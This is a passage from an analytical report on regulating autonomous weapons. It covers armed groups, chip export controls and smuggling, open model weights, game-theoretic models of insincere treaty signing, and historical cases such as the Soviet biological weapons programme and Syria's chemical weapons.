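Armed groups are a harder problem because they can't join a treaty. Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, cites a 13-drone attack on Russian bases in Syria and an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* finds that free software and cheap consumer equipment have made it much easier for such groups to start.

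Russell, a computer scientist who supports a treaty, concedes that there seems to be no obvious way to stop anyone making a few autonomous weapons at home. A few of them would not be very different from a few remotely controlled ones. Russell worries about large numbers of them, because a small group runs out of pilots long before it runs out of drones, and autonomous weapons don't need pilots. He is right that they remove the need for pilots, but people still have to build, charge and arm the drones and carry them to the launch site, so a group of thirty would not suddenly be able to field ten thousand.

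A treaty could require its members to control sales and prosecute smugglers. Russell notes that, according to the UN, the Kargu drones in Libya reached armed groups despite an arms embargo. Kallenborn writes in *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* (The National Interest) that Israel investigated twenty people in 2021 for building and trafficking loitering munitions. Ordinary police work can handle such cases, but Kallenborn thinks the work becomes much harder if autonomous weapons have different rules, since customs officers would have to work out whether a particular drone is autonomous.

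Common parts also make an attack easier to deny. If a state, its enemy and a local militia all buy the same motors and processors, investigators can learn less from the wreckage about who launched the drone, so a member could break the treaty and blame the militia.

### Companies with something to hide

A factory that fully complies with a treaty can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that dual-use sites hold sensitive information, and that nobody yet knows whether inspecting AI on the necessary scale would be affordable. Ukraine alone has nearly as many drone makers, not counting their suppliers, as there are nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors worldwide. Chemical companies have come to accept routine inspections, but a start-up whose whole value lies in its targeting software has more to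 lose by letting inspectors in.

There is little direct evidence that AI companies would lobby against weapons inspectors, since no government has proposed sending any. The closest evidence comes from chip sales. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia lobbied to sell more AI chips to China while its chief executive insisted there was no evidence of smuggling. At the US government's request, Nvidia then audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could find only about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Because Nvidia had a commercial interest in the result, an independent inspector's findings would be more credible.

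### Export controls on advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences and enforces the rules, and the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers.

The US has both loosened and tightened its chip export rules this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but few chips followed. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In November, Grunewald estimated the number at about 40,000.

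On 16 November, BIS moved against a workaround in which Chinese companies rent chips in other countries' data centres. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the interim rule as a response to "remote computing arrangements". The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

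Export controls have kept a good deal of computing power from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that these companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough fast memory.

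Export controls have also failed to stop large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is three quarters, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found restricted chips still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Even so, by Epoch's central estimate, China's legal and smuggled chips together make up only about 8 percent of the world total.

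A control that some chips evade can still be useful for frontier models, because a developer has to gather thousands of chips in one place. It is nearly useless for a small targeting network, since one smuggled chip running for six weeks provides the 1,000 chip-hours in the earlier example. Customs records could help governments find large undeclared data centres, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that a state can stay out of those records by using older chips or making its own.

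Export controls also limit only the buyer. American forces can use as many of these chips as they like, so China has little reason to see the controls as arms control.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and sellers' terms

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member should control. It has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. Members decide by consensus and apply the lists through their own licensing offices and customs services. Russia belongs to it, while China, which makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, does not.

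The lists gain legal force when governments copy them into law. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the European Commission did this in September 2026 for decisions taken in 2025, adding some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. Weapons that the arrangement has stopped are hard to identify, partly because refused licences leave little public trace. The arrangement has clearly not kept ordinary cameras, motors and small computers out of attack drones, and a list broad enough to do so would cover much of the electronics trade.

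Sellers that set their own limits on supply also have to enforce them. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Ukraine still imported hundreds of thousands of Chinese drones that year. DJI couldn't control every shop in other countries, such as Poland, where buyers could still get its drones.

A software company has more control over how its model is used if the model stays on its own servers, because it can close a customer's account. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file and run it on a computer with no internet connection. Withdrawing the licence or deleting the company's own copy doesn't affect the other copies. That is why Meta's ban on military use did not stop the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama 2. Even an unpublished model can leak. Lamberth and Scharre recall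 that Meta tried to restrict access to the first LLaMA, but somebody posted it online.

Governments have limited control over the supply of AI models. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights under export control in January 2025, but it covered only certain advanced models whose developers had kept the weights private.

### What a treaty can still limit

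If anyone can build the weapon and nobody can take the software back, a treaty meant to keep the technology out of people's hands is likely to disarm only the honest. Most arms treaties never tried to keep technology out of people's hands. Lamberth and Scharre point out that agreements from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries restricted gas, aircraft and submarines without restricting chemistry or engines. Several failed in war, but mostly because of how the weapons worked. For example, the rules required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, which made them easy targets even for lightly armed ships.

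Rules on use therefore remain the most workable when the technology is commercially available. A duty to record who ordered each attack applies equally to a $450 drone and a $5 million one, wherever the parts came from. A ban on deploying armed drones in a particular area also remains workable, as long as patrols can find the drones.

Limits on mass production are more doubtful. Russell wants drone makers to check their customers and intelligence agencies to look for people stockpiling parts. This could work against an armed group, since an unknown buyer who orders 100,000 motors stands out. It would do very little about Ukraine or Russia, which already legally make drones by the million. Kallenborn suggests more narrowly that the United States consider binding limits on massive swarms designed to kill people, while opposing any broad ban. A limit on swarms would at least cover something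 armies have to rehearse, and other states might see the rehearsals.

Design rules could also slow conversion. Russell proposes building remotely controlled weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that software alone could not convert them. The 200 technicians would then have to handle every weapon, and if rewiring took two hours per drone, they would need about four months instead of ten days. The rule suits drones that release missiles or bombs, but it works poorly for small attack drones. Many of these explode on impact, so software that can steer one into a lorry can attack without a separate command to fire.

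## Whether weak verification invites insincere signing

Insincere signing means joining a treaty while already intending not to comply. A government that wants autonomous weapons can stay out of a treaty that bans them, but if nobody can check compliance, it could instead join, take credit for joining and build the weapons anyway. Plenty of states break treaties they joined in good faith, so a breach alone rarely proves that a government signed insincerely.

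### Four members with the same drones

Suppose a treaty bans weapons that choose their own targets, and four members each own 5,000 attack drones. Country A means to comply and does. Country B also means to comply, but its defence ministry doesn't notice that a contractor's software update lets the drones attack without an operator. Country C complies for six years, until a neighbour invades and Country C's new government switches on an autonomous mode. Country D's generals had the software for an autonomous mode ready before their foreign minister signed the treaty.

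Only Country D signed insincerely. An inspector who could read the code would find the same function in the drones of B, C and D, and without access to the code would see no difference between any of the four countries. If caught, D would falsely blame a contractor, and B would truthfully give the same explanation.

The evidence that separates Country B from Country D is mostly about when somebody ordered the software and who knew about it, and ministries keep that evidence in secret files. Defectors and archives sometimes reveal it decades later, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the other treaty members have to respond long before then. Country B may need only technical help, while leniency towards Country D would reward it for lying.

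It can be hard to tell whether a party joined an agreement sincerely, even when the facts are public. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, point out that the European Union joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a ban on hormone-treated beef that probably broke the new rules. The WTO later ruled against the ban. European officials may have joined expecting to lose, or they may have thought they could defend the ban on health grounds.

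Changes of mind like Country C's are common, and they are one reason governments write treaties. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, explains that almost all theories of credible commitment assume a promise that suits a government today may not suit it later.

States usually join a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it won't become a party. Simmons notes that a state must carry out the treaty's terms only if it ratifies, and that nothing obliges it to ratify. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without a politically viable plan for making the required emissions cuts, but was never bound to make them because it didn't ratify.

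The term "insincere signing" is slightly misleading, because most of the danger comes from states that ratify. A signature alone might win a government some praise, but ratification leads rivals to believe that they can safely restrain themselves in return.

Ratification can also discourage governments that intend to cheat from joining a treaty. In most countries it needs a majority in the legislature, and Simmons describes the argument that a government wouldn't go through a politically difficult ratification for a treaty it meant to break. This works only where ratification is difficult, and a ruler who controls parliament can ratify quickly.

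### When joining and cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how the chance of detection affects these choices. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published study.

Staying out of the treaty is worth 0. Joining brings a benefit b, such as praise, aid or restraint by rivals. A state that complies loses c, mostly the military value of the weapons it gives up. A state that joins and cheats avoids that loss, but it loses L if the others catch it, which happens with probability p. Joining and complying is therefore worth b − c, and joining and cheating is worth b − pL.

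Let b be 2 and L be 10. For a state that badly wants the weapons, c might be 5. Complying is then worth −3, so the state never complies. Cheating is worth 2 − 10p, so the state joins and cheats if p, the chance of detection, is below 0.2, and stays out if it is higher.

A state with little use for the weapons might have a c of only 1. Complying is worth 1 to that state, and cheating is worth more only if p is below 0.1. It cheats if the chance of detection is under 10 percent and complies if it is higher. In general, a state joins and cheats when

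p < min(b, c) ÷ L,

where min(b, c) is the smaller of the two.

Detection is useful here only because it leads to a loss. If other governments were reluctant to react, and the loss L were therefore 5 instead of 10, both thresholds would double.

Suppose there are 100 states. Fifty have little use for the weapons, and thirty want them badly. The other twenty also have little use for them but have dangerous neighbours, so they join the treaty only if they expect at least nine in ten of the other members to comply.

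| Chance of detecting a cheat | Members | Members that comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 15% | 80 | 50 | 63% |
| 25% | 70 | 70 | 100% |

Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 15 percent makes fifty states give up their weapons. Raising it from 15 to 25 percent drives out the thirty cheats and persuades the twenty cautious states to join. This second increase leaves the treaty with ten fewer members but twenty more states that comply.

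The compliance rate is a poor guide to whether states changed their weapons. Without the cautious states, it would still have risen from 63 to 100 percent, but only because the cheats had left, and no state would have changed what weapons it had. This is the screening effect, in which compliance looks high because most of the states that joined would have complied anyway.

The twenty cautious states might not join after all. Thirty heavily armed states are now openly outside the treaty, and a cautious state with a dangerous neighbour among them is hardly safer than when that neighbour was cheating inside it. If all twenty stayed out for that reason, membership would fall to fifty.

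Better detection can also deter an honest government that isn't sure it can comply. Suppose it would never cheat on purpose but sees a 50 percent chance of ending up like Country B, which took on the burden of trying to comply and broke the rules anyway. Joining is then worth 2 − 1 − 0.5 × 10p, which is negative once p is above 0.2. The treaty could punish honest failures less, but other members would first have to distinguish countries like B from countries like D.

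### Why good compliance can mean an easy treaty

Chayes and Chayes (1993), the best-known optimists about compliance, argue in *On Compliance* that states generally keep the treaties they join. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, and those states defended their interests when they negotiated its text. Afterwards, officials mostly follow the rules because deciding each time whether to obey would take effort. Inside a bureaucracy, anyone who proposes an open violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Chayes and Chayes also think many breaches don't come from a decision to cheat, which would make Country B a more typical violator than Country D.

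They acknowledge that this is an assumption, chosen because it helps people who want to improve compliance. They don't think anyone can measure how well states comply in general. They note that Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never violated its borders with Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it isn't obvious how to rate its overall compliance.

The assumption makes sense for someone drafting a treaty, but it won't reassure a government that suspects its neighbour of being Country D. Even Chayes and Chayes want breaches to be visible. Elsewhere they argue that a deliberate violator who was likely to be discovered would be deterred, with or without sanctions, because discovery reduces what the violator gains.

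Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it means much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Finding few in either, she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without realizing that her orchestras have probably switched to easier music.

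Governments also choose how much a treaty will demand of them. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement because a state gains almost nothing by breaking them. Deeper treaties are more tempting to break, so they need heavier punishments.

In their example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of retaliating forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

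In the earlier calculation, depth corresponds to c, the burden of complying. If diplomats weaken a text until that burden is only 0.1, states with that burden will comply whenever the chance of detection is above 1 percent. A treaty that almost nobody can verify could therefore have an almost perfect compliance record. A ban limited to weapons that meet China's narrow 2022 definition of "unacceptable" would probably have such a record.

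### The dispute over an IMF rule

The most detailed statistical argument about screening concerns a currency rule. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty obliges states that accept it to let people buy and use foreign currency for ordinary international payments. States can choose whether to accept it, but they can't formally withdraw their acceptance. In 2000 Simmons found that states that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar states that hadn't.

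Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, while other states did so in 76 percent. But governments chose whether to accept the rule. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug, so nobody can separate the drug's effect from the differences between patients who took it and those who didn't.

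The timing supports this concern. The share of these states with restrictions began to fall steeply about four years before they accepted, dropping from 70 to 31 percent. In those years they behaved much like states that had already accepted. The IMF encouraged this by urging members to accept only once they had removed most or all of their restrictions.

Von Stein then used a statistical model that tries to correct for hidden causes of both accepting the rule and complying with it, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, the rule made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. After that, the effect almost vanished. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had found.

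Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Others could learn nothing from a promise that anybody could make without any downside, so a serious treaty ought to attract mainly governments that expect to keep it. Those governments may still be tempted to break it later, but they have a reason to resist because they have staked their reputation on it. The treaty may also be the reason a government brings its policies into line before joining.

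They also found that one variable in the model perfectly predicted that a state had accepted the rule. Estimates from such a model don't converge on the right answer, however much data is used. When they removed only the correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each handled time.

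Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare states that accepted the rule with similar states that hadn't. For 66 cases of acceptance, they looked for states with the same record of restrictions over the previous four years, and they found matches for 42 to 47 of them. In the year after accepting, states were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

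That interval is wide enough to include both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's original 27. The rule probably held some governments back for a year or so, but the evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Matching also assumes that paired states don't differ in any hidden way that matters. Simmons and Hopkins used membership of the world trade agreement and openness to foreign capital as signs of a government's will to liberalise. Those signs are reasonable for economic policy, but no comparable public sign would show whether a general intends to keep a secret weapon.

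The IMF also acted as a gatekeeper. The CCW has no equivalent, so any state can join one of its protocols without first having its drones examined.

### Who ratifies human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are probably the best evidence that governments will join agreements they don't keep. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But after Hathaway allowed for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with worse records. No treaty was reliably associated with better records, although full democracies that ratified tended to do better.

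Hathaway argues that a treaty lets a government announce a position as well as accept a duty. If other countries reward the announcement but hardly check what the government does afterwards, it can collect the reward without changing anything. Ratifying may even reduce pressure for real reform, which could explain how a treaty makes things worse.

Ratification figures fit this account. Hathaway reports in *The Cost of Commitment* (2003) that 47 percent of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50 percent of those with none. About 40 percent of the worst torturers had ratified the Convention Against Torture, as had about 40 percent of countries with no recorded torture. Afghanistan and Colombia, where the state regularly used torture, ratified it in 1987, while Belgium and Iceland waited until the late 1990s.

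The earlier calculation predicts this when pL is very small. A state then gives up almost nothing by joining, so even one that would lose a great deal by complying has no reason to stay out.

Still, the numbers don't prove insincerity. Hathaway points out that countries with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. Some of those governments may have sincerely wanted reform but failed to control their own police, like Country B with its contractor. A database of ratifications and abuses doesn't show which governments were sincere.

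Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argues that whether a country joins a human rights treaty depends on who can enforce it at home. In a democracy, courts, legislators and campaigners may force the government to keep its word. A democracy with a poor record should therefore be more hesitant to join than a dictatorship with an equally poor record, because the treaty might change what the democracy does. If that is right, staying out can be a sign that a government takes the treaty seriously.

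### An experiment on American policymakers

All of this evidence comes from what governments did, whereas Hafner-Burton and colleagues asked policymakers what they would do. They recruited 95 Americans with an average of 22 years' experience in government, business or interest groups, including former members of Congress and former senior officials from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office.

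Each person read about a trade agreement that would benefit countries more if others also joined and complied. Some, chosen at random, read that an independent body would promptly punish violators by taking away some of the agreement's benefits, and the rest read that there would be no formal punishment. Everyone then estimated how likely they were to sign. Next they learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and they estimated again.

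| Chance of signing | People before the warning | People after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 12 |
| 21–40% | 3 | 22 |
| 41–60% | 26 | 25 |
| 61–80% | 45 | 27 |
| 81–100% | 16 | 9 |

Before the warning, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60 percent. Afterwards, only 36 did. The average fell by 0.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 15 percentage points. (The published counts give a slightly smaller fall of 0.68, or about 14 points.) The p-value was below one in ten million, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

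Formal punishment made little difference. The warning reduced willingness to sign by only 3 points more among people who had read about the enforcement body than among those who hadn't, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that something else must put these people off signing, such as damage to their country's reputation or informal retaliation.

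The paper claims to "confidently reject" the idea that formal enforcement is what deters people, but a sample of 95 is too small to support that confidence. Given the uncertainty in its regression, enforcement could have added as much as 12 points to the fall in willingness to sign or reduced it by about 5. Enforcement might still explain a useful part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it, because people who had read that there would be no punishment also became less willing to sign.

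Patience seemed to matter more. The researchers offered each person a series of choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. After the warning, someone one standard deviation above average in patience was about 11 points less willing to sign than someone one standard deviation below. The same comparison for dislike of risk gives a gap of about 12 points. Patient people may care more about consequences that arrive slowly, such as a damaged reputation. But researchers can't assign patience at random, so some other trait may explain the difference.

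The warning also reminded people in both groups that failing to comply could reduce their country's credibility, so the reminder doesn't bias the comparison between them. It may have enlarged the overall fall, because some people might not have thought of credibility on their own. Each person also answered twice, and some may have lowered their second answer to look principled, although the researchers promised anonymity.

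The experiment's most important limit as evidence on insincere signing is the wording of its warning, which described a country that might be *unable* to comply, like Country B. Participants were not told that their government secretly planned to cheat, or how likely other countries were to notice. The experiment is good evidence that experienced Americans dislike making promises their country may not keep, but it provides little evidence about a government that has already decided to break its promise and expects to get away with it.

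### From trade and torture to secret weapons

Each body of evidence differs from a hidden weapons programme in its own way. The ratings in this table are judgements.

| | Trade and currency rules | Human rights treaties | Secret weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that others notice a breach | High | Mixed | Low |
| Likely response | Retaliation or lost business | Criticism, rarely more | Rearmament, if others find out in time |
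| Harm to members that comply | Moderate | Usually little | Possibly severe |

A reputation for honesty is worth protecting when others can see what a government does. Exporters soon notice a new tariff, and banks notice blocked payments. Simmons notes that reputation may do much less to sustain agreements where behaviour is difficult to observe, and targeting software fits that description. The American policymakers might have answered quite differently if they had read that nobody would ever detect a violation.

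Human rights treaties are closer to an unverified weapons treaty, since the expected penalty for cheating on them is also small, though for a different reason. Other countries often learn about torture, but they can't credibly threaten to retaliate in kind because, as Hathaway observes, no government would torture its own citizens to punish another for torturing its people. Under an unverified weapons treaty, a victim can retaliate in kind by building the same weapon, so L may be large, but the expected penalty is small because p is small.

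Insincere members also do much more damage to a weapons treaty than to a human rights treaty. When one state tortures its citizens, the others can still safely keep their own promises, so sincere states have little reason to leave. But a state that secretly keeps autonomous drones gains most when its neighbours have given theirs up, so a few suspected cheats could keep cautious states out of a weapons treaty.

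Some arms treaties have dealt with insincere signing by inspecting members. The political scientist Dai contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which has routine and special inspections, with most human rights bodies, which do not. The CCW's draft on autonomous weapons provides for no inspections, so it resembles the human rights treaties more than the nuclear one.

Hathaway's finding about democracies may apply only partly to military AI. Courts and campaigners can't enforce a rule unless they know somebody has broken it. Torture leaves victims and witnesses, but people outside the army may see no sign of a drone's autonomous mode until somebody uses it.

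An open society is still more likely to leak. Suppose two states both want autonomous weapons badly, with c at 5. One has journalists and a watchful budget committee, which give it a 30 percent chance of exposure, while the other is a dictatorship with a 5 percent chance. The open state stays out because joining and cheating would be worth −1 to it, while the dictatorship joins and cheats for a payoff of 1.5. When international verification is weak, a treaty's members could therefore include states that want the weapons as much as those that stayed out, and that are cheating.

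The idea that weak verification invites insincere signing doesn't fit the behaviour of today's opponents very well. Russia has opposed even negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. If such a treaty would be easy to break, Russia should have been willing to support one and then ignore it.

The consensus rule partly explains why a state would block a treaty instead of signing it and cheating, because a state that can block keeps its weapons with no risk of being caught. But in the calculation, blocking is worth 0 and cheating with a 5 percent chance of detection is worth 1.5. A government that prefers to block must think that membership brings little benefit or that cheating is riskier than it looks, for example because wreckage and witnesses might expose it after an attack. Russia would probably gain little from the praise for signing.

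The states most likely to sign insincerely may therefore be those that want something from membership, such as aid, technology or a better reputation with foreign buyers. Diplomats often add such rewards to attract reluctant governments, but larger rewards require better verification to keep out the same insincere signers. If b doubled from 2 to 4, for example, a state with a c of 5 would join and cheat whenever the chance of detection was below 40 percent, rather than 20 percent.

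## What happened under earlier treaties with weak verification

In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Historians think its leaders had probably already approved a large new programme to develop them. If so, it is the biggest known case of a state signing an arms control treaty without intending to comply. Later treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions gave their members different opportunities to cheat, and the treaties failed in different ways.

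### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Because the Americans agreed to the removal, it is poor evidence of Soviet bad faith. American officials had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful, which presumably made undetected cheating seem less dangerous.

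A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and systems to deliver them. Seven or eight of the plants existed mainly for a future war, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Much of the danger therefore came from the short breakout time rather than from finished weapons, as it would with drones that need only new software.

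Soviet factories used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that this existing civilian industry gave plausible cover to the biological weapons work of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly reported to the military.

### Whether Moscow signed intending to cheat

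Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, just over three months before the signing. Zilinskas mostly dates the decision between 1969 and 1971, though in one passage he gives about 1972. They wrote a history of the programme together, so their accounts don't independently confirm each other. The director of an institute that took part has since dated the first decree on the work to 1973, after the signing.

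Even if the Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons programme as late as 1973, it was already doing so in March 1975, when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty took effect. It had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and the convention required it to destroy what it had.

There is no direct proof of what the Soviet leaders intended. Zilinskas notes that all the Soviet documents from the time are still classified. Most of the evidence comes from Biopreparat's scientists, who weren't cleared to know about top-level decisions. For example, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly wrote a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging the leadership to develop weapons with modern biotechnology. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, but he never read the memorandum and knew about it only from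 friends.

Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet genetics, which was decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He doesn't seem to have cared much about weapons, but he reportedly said that the party would fully support one weapon and wouldn't pay for ten new drugs. His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Part of the pressure in Moscow came from scientists who wanted laboratories. The calculation in the previous section leaves this motive out, because it assumes that a state cheats to get the weapon.

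The Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a covert American programme until 1971, well after Nixon had ended the real one. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that these reports didn't affect the Soviet decision, and notes that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention them. But those documents are too late to show what anybody believed in 1971. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, but says that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to get funding for weapons.

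A government that signs a treaty while planning to break it out of fear is still insincere, but its motive matters for verification because inspections might reassure it. Inspections would have had to be very thorough to reassure the Soviet government. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also suppose that the weapons work had moved to universities and private companies.

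Moscow very probably signed the treaty intending to cheat, but only a few people may have had that intention. Hardly anyone had the special clearance for the programme, and Brezhnev left most military decisions to the defence ministry. Some of the diplomats who negotiated the treaty may have been sincere.

Whether weak verification encouraged the decision is harder to establish. Zilinskas lists six factors behind it, including the high probability that the programme could stay secret. That is a reasonable inference, but no record shows a Soviet leader making the argument.

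### How the secret came out

In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected an accident at a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who had worked in it, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had by then been in force for fourteen and a half years.

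*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes papers kept by a Central Committee official that show how the Kremlin reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister objected that an exchange would contradict all the earlier Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. In May, after the American and British ambassadors had protested, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev a letter that gave a misleading account of the programme. Hoffman says Gorbachev's role before this letter is unclear, but Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders.

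Detection didn't end the violation. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Western experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 left more suspicious. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to close it, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Its negotiators then dragged out the talks on access, which ended in 1996.

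Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Russia denies having any biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Zilinskas fears a new programme, partly because Putin predicted in 2012 that future weapons would include "genetic" ones. That prediction and the closed laboratories are weak evidence of a programme, but without inspections nobody outside Russia can rule one out.

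From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. These objections can both be right when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Wan and colleagues write that the same major powers that blocked the protocol are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. That simplifies the history a little, because several other governments had tried to weaken the text but the American decision ended the talks.

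### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks. Members declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch members destroy the weapons and routinely visit the civilian plants. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, though none ever has. The inspected state can hide unrelated secrets but can't simply refuse the inspection.

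The penalties are much weaker than the inspections. Members can recommend "collective measures" against a violator or refer a grave case to the Security Council. Bromund is generally sceptical of international enforcement, but he is right to say, in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* (2018), that nobody who has followed the gas attacks in Syria will find these threats potent.

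Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under American and Russian pressure, to avoid Western air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). President Assad therefore had a strong reason to join even if he did not want to disarm.

Syria did give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms the destruction of all the chemicals that left the country in 2014, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. But inspectors soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. Since 2014 they have reported 26 issues with it, of which they had resolved only seven by May 2026.

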